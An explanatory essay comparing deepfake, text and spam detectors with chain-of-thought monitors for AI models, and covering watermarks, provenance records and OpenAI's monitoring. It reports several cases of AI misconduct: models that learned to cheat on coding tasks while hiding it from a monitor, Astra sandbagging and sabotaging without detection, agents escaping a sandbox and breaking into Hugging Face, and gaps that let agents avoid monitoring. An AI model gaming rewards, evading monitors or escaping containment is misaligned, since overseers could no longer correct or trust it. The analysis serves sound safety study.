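*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on material posted on social media or submitted to a detection service during 2024. The dataset contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. The AUROC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower on video, 48% lower on audio and 45% lower on images than on older benchmarks. A detector whose AUROC fell by half from near 1 would do about as well as random guessing. Commercial detectors did better than open-source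 ones but not as well as forensic analysts, and *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that no commercial detector reached 90% accuracy.

Poor tuning explains part of the gap. In the original tests, three open-source detectors retrained on the new material were right 61% to 69% of the time, compared with 82% for the best commercial one. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) got 81% from one of these methods by adjusting its training settings. The older benchmarks were also too easy. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes much of the apparent progress to accidental differences between the real and fake files in a collection.

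Pirogov and Artemev (2025) tested detectors on more than 500,000 deepfake images that they made for *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*. Fewer than half of the detectors had an AUROC above 60%, and ordinary image compression lowered the scores further. The benchmark is linked to Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks and has an interest in showing that other detectors fail.

Most people who shared deepfakes in 2024 were probably trying to fool viewers rather than software. The drop in accuracy is therefore mostly concept drift, like the decline of the Android malware detectors in *TESSERACT*. Forgers who tested their work against a detector first would presumably evade detection even more often.

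### When one training run contains both sides

In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN), a way of training a generator and a detector against each other.

1. The detector receives a batch of real items, such as photographs of faces, and a batch of generated ones. The training program adjusts it to tell them apart better.
2. The generator produces a new batch, and the program adjusts it so that the detector rates its items as more likely to be real. The detector's gradient shows which changes would help most.
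3. The program repeats both steps many thousands of times.

If *D*(*x*) is the detector's estimate that item *x* is real, the two networks are playing

$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb E_{x\sim p_{\text{real}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb E_{x\sim p_{\text{gen}}}[\log(1-D(x))]$$

Against a generator that stays fixed, the best possible detector gives each item the score

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x)+p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

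The best possible detector gives a score of 0.75 to a face that is three times as common among the real photographs as among the generated ones. If the generator improves until every face is equally common in both, the best score for everything is 0.5. The total variation distance is then zero, and no detector can beat guessing. Successful training therefore leaves the detector useless. But a detector may also score everything near 0.5 because it is weak, in which case a better one could still find differences.

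Training may never reach that point. Suppose a generator overuses a phrase by an amount *x* compared with people, and the detector gives the phrase a weight *y* as evidence of machine writing. The detector's advantage is *x* times *y*. In each round, the generator lowers *x* by the current *y*, and the detector then raises *y* by the new *x*.

| Round | Generator's overuse of the phrase (*x*) | Detector's weight on it (*y*) |
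|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 |

After six rounds, the generator and detector are back where they began. The contest would stop only if both numbers were zero at once. In round 2, the generator uses the phrase exactly as often as people do, but the detector still treats it as suspicious, so the generator keeps using it less and ends up avoiding it. Smaller steps slow the loop but don't end it. The spammers in Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game cycled in much the same way. Real GANs are far more complicated. Some settle, while others keep cycling or end up with a generator that produces only a few kinds of item. Keeping old outputs in the detector's training data can help. Jurečková and colleagues did this with altered malware.

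### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers can have a second model, called a monitor, read this reasoning and flag signs of cheating or sabotage. The monitor is then a detector, and the first model is the generator.

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported that their model sometimes cheated on programming tasks and wrote in its reasoning that it was going to. When they trained the model with a penalty for reasoning flagged by a monitor, it eventually learned to cheat without mentioning it, and the monitor no longer reliably detected the cheating.

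To use invented numbers, suppose a model earns 1 for completing a task, can complete it honestly 40% of the time, and loses 1 if a monitor flags its reasoning. Cheating openly then earns 0, honest work earns 0.4 on average, and cheating without mentioning it earns 1. This last option earns the most because the penalty applies only to what the monitor can read and doesn't remove the reward for cheating.

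The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers against training chains of thought to "look nice", all else being equal, in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September 2026 recommend hiding the reasoning from the automated graders that assign rewards, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This removes the direct pressure on the reasoning, but some indirect pressure may remain. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so habits that graders reward in the answer could carry over to the reasoning.

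Early in 2026, the evidence looked reassuring because most models rarely managed to control their own reasoning. OpenAI and university researchers had tested whether models could follow instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding the word "chromosome" while working through a genetics question. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. The other models' success rates ranged from 0.1% to 36.1%, and most were under 10%.

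The results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, were worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes completed sabotage tasks too. The model's system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The finding is more credible because OpenAI published it against its own product.

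OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol did. In a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own programming work, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the monitors work equally well on both models, this means Astra misbehaved less, but a model that is harder to monitor would also receive fewer flags for the same behaviour.

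A developer can also make monitoring harder without training against a monitor. According to Fortune (2026), some safety researchers objected to Astra's "looped" architecture, less because of Astra itself than because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

### Applying the five explanations

Feedback helps generators most against public text detectors. The maker of a humanizer, a tool that rewrites AI text to avoid detection, can test drafts on these detectors as often as they like, much as a malware author can test code on a purchased antivirus product. An AI developer can keep the verdicts of its own monitor private, but it loses that advantage as soon as it uses them to train the model being monitored.

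Writing style is easy to fake. The traces that deepfake detectors look for may also be easy to remove without spoiling the fake, since viewers rarely notice them and ordinary compression can remove some. Written reasoning could be much harder to fake if a model can't do a difficult task without it. OpenAI has seen no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent text, and suggests that Astra's ability to evade monitors "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks". That protection will weaken if later models can do harder tasks without written reasoning.

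A false positive can wreck a student's degree, so a university needs a very low false positive rate and has to accept many misses. A developer that wrongly stops its own training run loses only time and money, so it can tolerate more false positives. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, a rule no university could apply to its students.

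A student who submits an AI-written essay gains only a grade, but a deepfake fraud can make as much money as a fake invoice. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* notes that recent investment scams have used synthetic videos of the governor of the Bank of Italy. Profit is a poor guide to how a model in training will behave, because the model earns no money and repeats whatever training rewards.

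Reliable labelled examples are hard to get for all three detectors. Text from before ChatGPT is the only large supply of writing that is certainly human, and it is getting older. Deciding whether a circulating video is fake can require an expert. Developers can make labelled examples by telling a model to misbehave, but unprompted misbehaviour may look different.

### Watermarks and provenance records

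A developer can make its generator's output easier to recognise by marking it. In one kind of text watermark, software uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into two halves, and nudges the model towards one of them. Anyone with the key can count how many words fall in that half. Suppose it supplies 50% of the words in human text and 60% in marked text. A 400-word essay would then contain, on average, 200 of these words if it was human and 240 if it was marked. A human essay would reach 240 by chance only about once in 30,000 essays. A detector is limited by how much the two kinds of text differ, and the watermark deliberately increases that difference.

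Provenance records instead identify files from known sources. A camera or an editing program attaches a signed statement of where a file came from and how it has changed, and anyone can check the signature.

Like email authentication, a provenance record shows where an item came from but not whether the source is honest. A signed photograph, for example, can show a staged scene. Watermarking has no real equivalent in spam, because it needs the generator's cooperation and spammers had no reason to label their mail. The nearest parallel is an AI agent that signs its requests under Web Bot Auth. Both methods identify only those who cooperate, so detectors still have to deal with everyone else. Some models don't watermark their output, and rewriting text can weaken its watermark, so the lack of one is very weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

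Email authentication became more useful once Google could require it from bulk senders. A social network could require provenance records for political advertisements, but requiring them for ordinary posts would block many genuine pictures, because older cameras don't sign anything and websites often strip the record when someone uploads a file. Attestation has the same problem with older devices, but its issuer can limit how many accounts are verified with one phone, while there is no such limit on how many pictures a camera can sign.

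### What is different when a developer owns the generator

An AI developer can inspect its own model and switch it off, whereas email providers never had such control over spammers. After its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI expanded its monitoring to include the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it writes. Classifiers check these at every token (a word or part of one) and pass anything suspicious to other models, which examine the agent's reasoning and actions. According to Help Net Security, this adds about 20% to the computing that the monitored model uses.

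OpenAI then replayed its records of the July incident through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* also describes a September incident in which a model in training reached the internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The September result is better evidence of how well the system works, because OpenAI had built it with the July attack in mind.

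METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found several vulnerabilities in the system in a pilot review earlier in 2026, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, and Apollo Research will test four claims, including that reasoning behind an attempt to subvert safeguards would be detectable, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

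A developer can withhold feedback from a model more completely than an email provider can from spammers, but this takes more than leaving the monitor's score out of the reward. Engineers might train several versions of a model, discard those that the monitor flags and release the one it doesn't. If they do this often enough, they select for models that pass the monitor, even though no grader read the reasoning.

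If monitors' scores enter training, the generator learns much faster than a spammer could. A run that scored 500 outputs at each of 1,000 steps would produce 500,000 scores. Lowd and Meek's typical attack on a naive Bayes filter needed about half as many queries, but a spammer would have had to send them without being noticed. Training also adjusts the generator automatically after every batch, whereas a spammer had to work out what each failure meant.

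Another difference is that an AI detector can share blind spots with the model it checks. Spammers and filters had little in common, but a developer may use one language model to monitor another that learned from much of the same text. Extra detectors also help less when they fail on the same items. If two detectors each miss 10% of attempts independently, only 1% gets past both, but if they miss the same ones, 10% does. A second detector would have helped little in Karr and colleagues' tests on the 2023–25 abstracts. Pangram missed 96.6% of the humanized texts and GPTZero missed 96.1%, so at least 92.7% must have got past both.

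Spam filters could improve by learning from millions of misses because each one wasted only a second of someone's time. A developer can't safely rely on misses to improve a monitor that protects against serious harm, because a missed agent can break into another company. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

### An optimistic reading and a pessimistic one

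The contest over bulk spam gives some reason for optimism. Email providers beat it with a wide view of the traffic, quick updates and evidence that senders couldn't easily change. An AI developer is in a stronger position on all three. It can record every action its agents take, inspect their activations and stop them within minutes. Its generator also changes only when the developer trains it, so the developer can refuse to train it against the monitor. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now evaluates monitorability during training as well as before release. This would let the company notice a decline early enough to change course.

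CAPTCHAs and malware detectors both give reasons for pessimism about AI detectors. Text puzzles could no longer separate people from programs once programs read as well as people, and text detectors face the same problem as models write more like people. Monitors that read a model's reasoning have an advantage only while models need to reason in words that people can follow, and Astra's results suggest that this advantage is shrinking. Intruders bypassed malware detectors that stopped over 99% of malicious files, and METR and Redwood have already found a way to bypass OpenAI's monitoring.

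The pessimist is closer to the truth about a single essay, because one text contains too little evidence and nobody can make a humanizer's users cooperate. The outlook for monitoring is less settled, because developers still control most of the conditions that favour the generator. Commercial competition pushes them to give up some of that control, for example by adopting an architecture that makes reasoning harder to read. In December 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed levels of capability, but they left open who would enforce these limits. They wanted the criteria for the first level to focus on whether people can still monitor the models, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).
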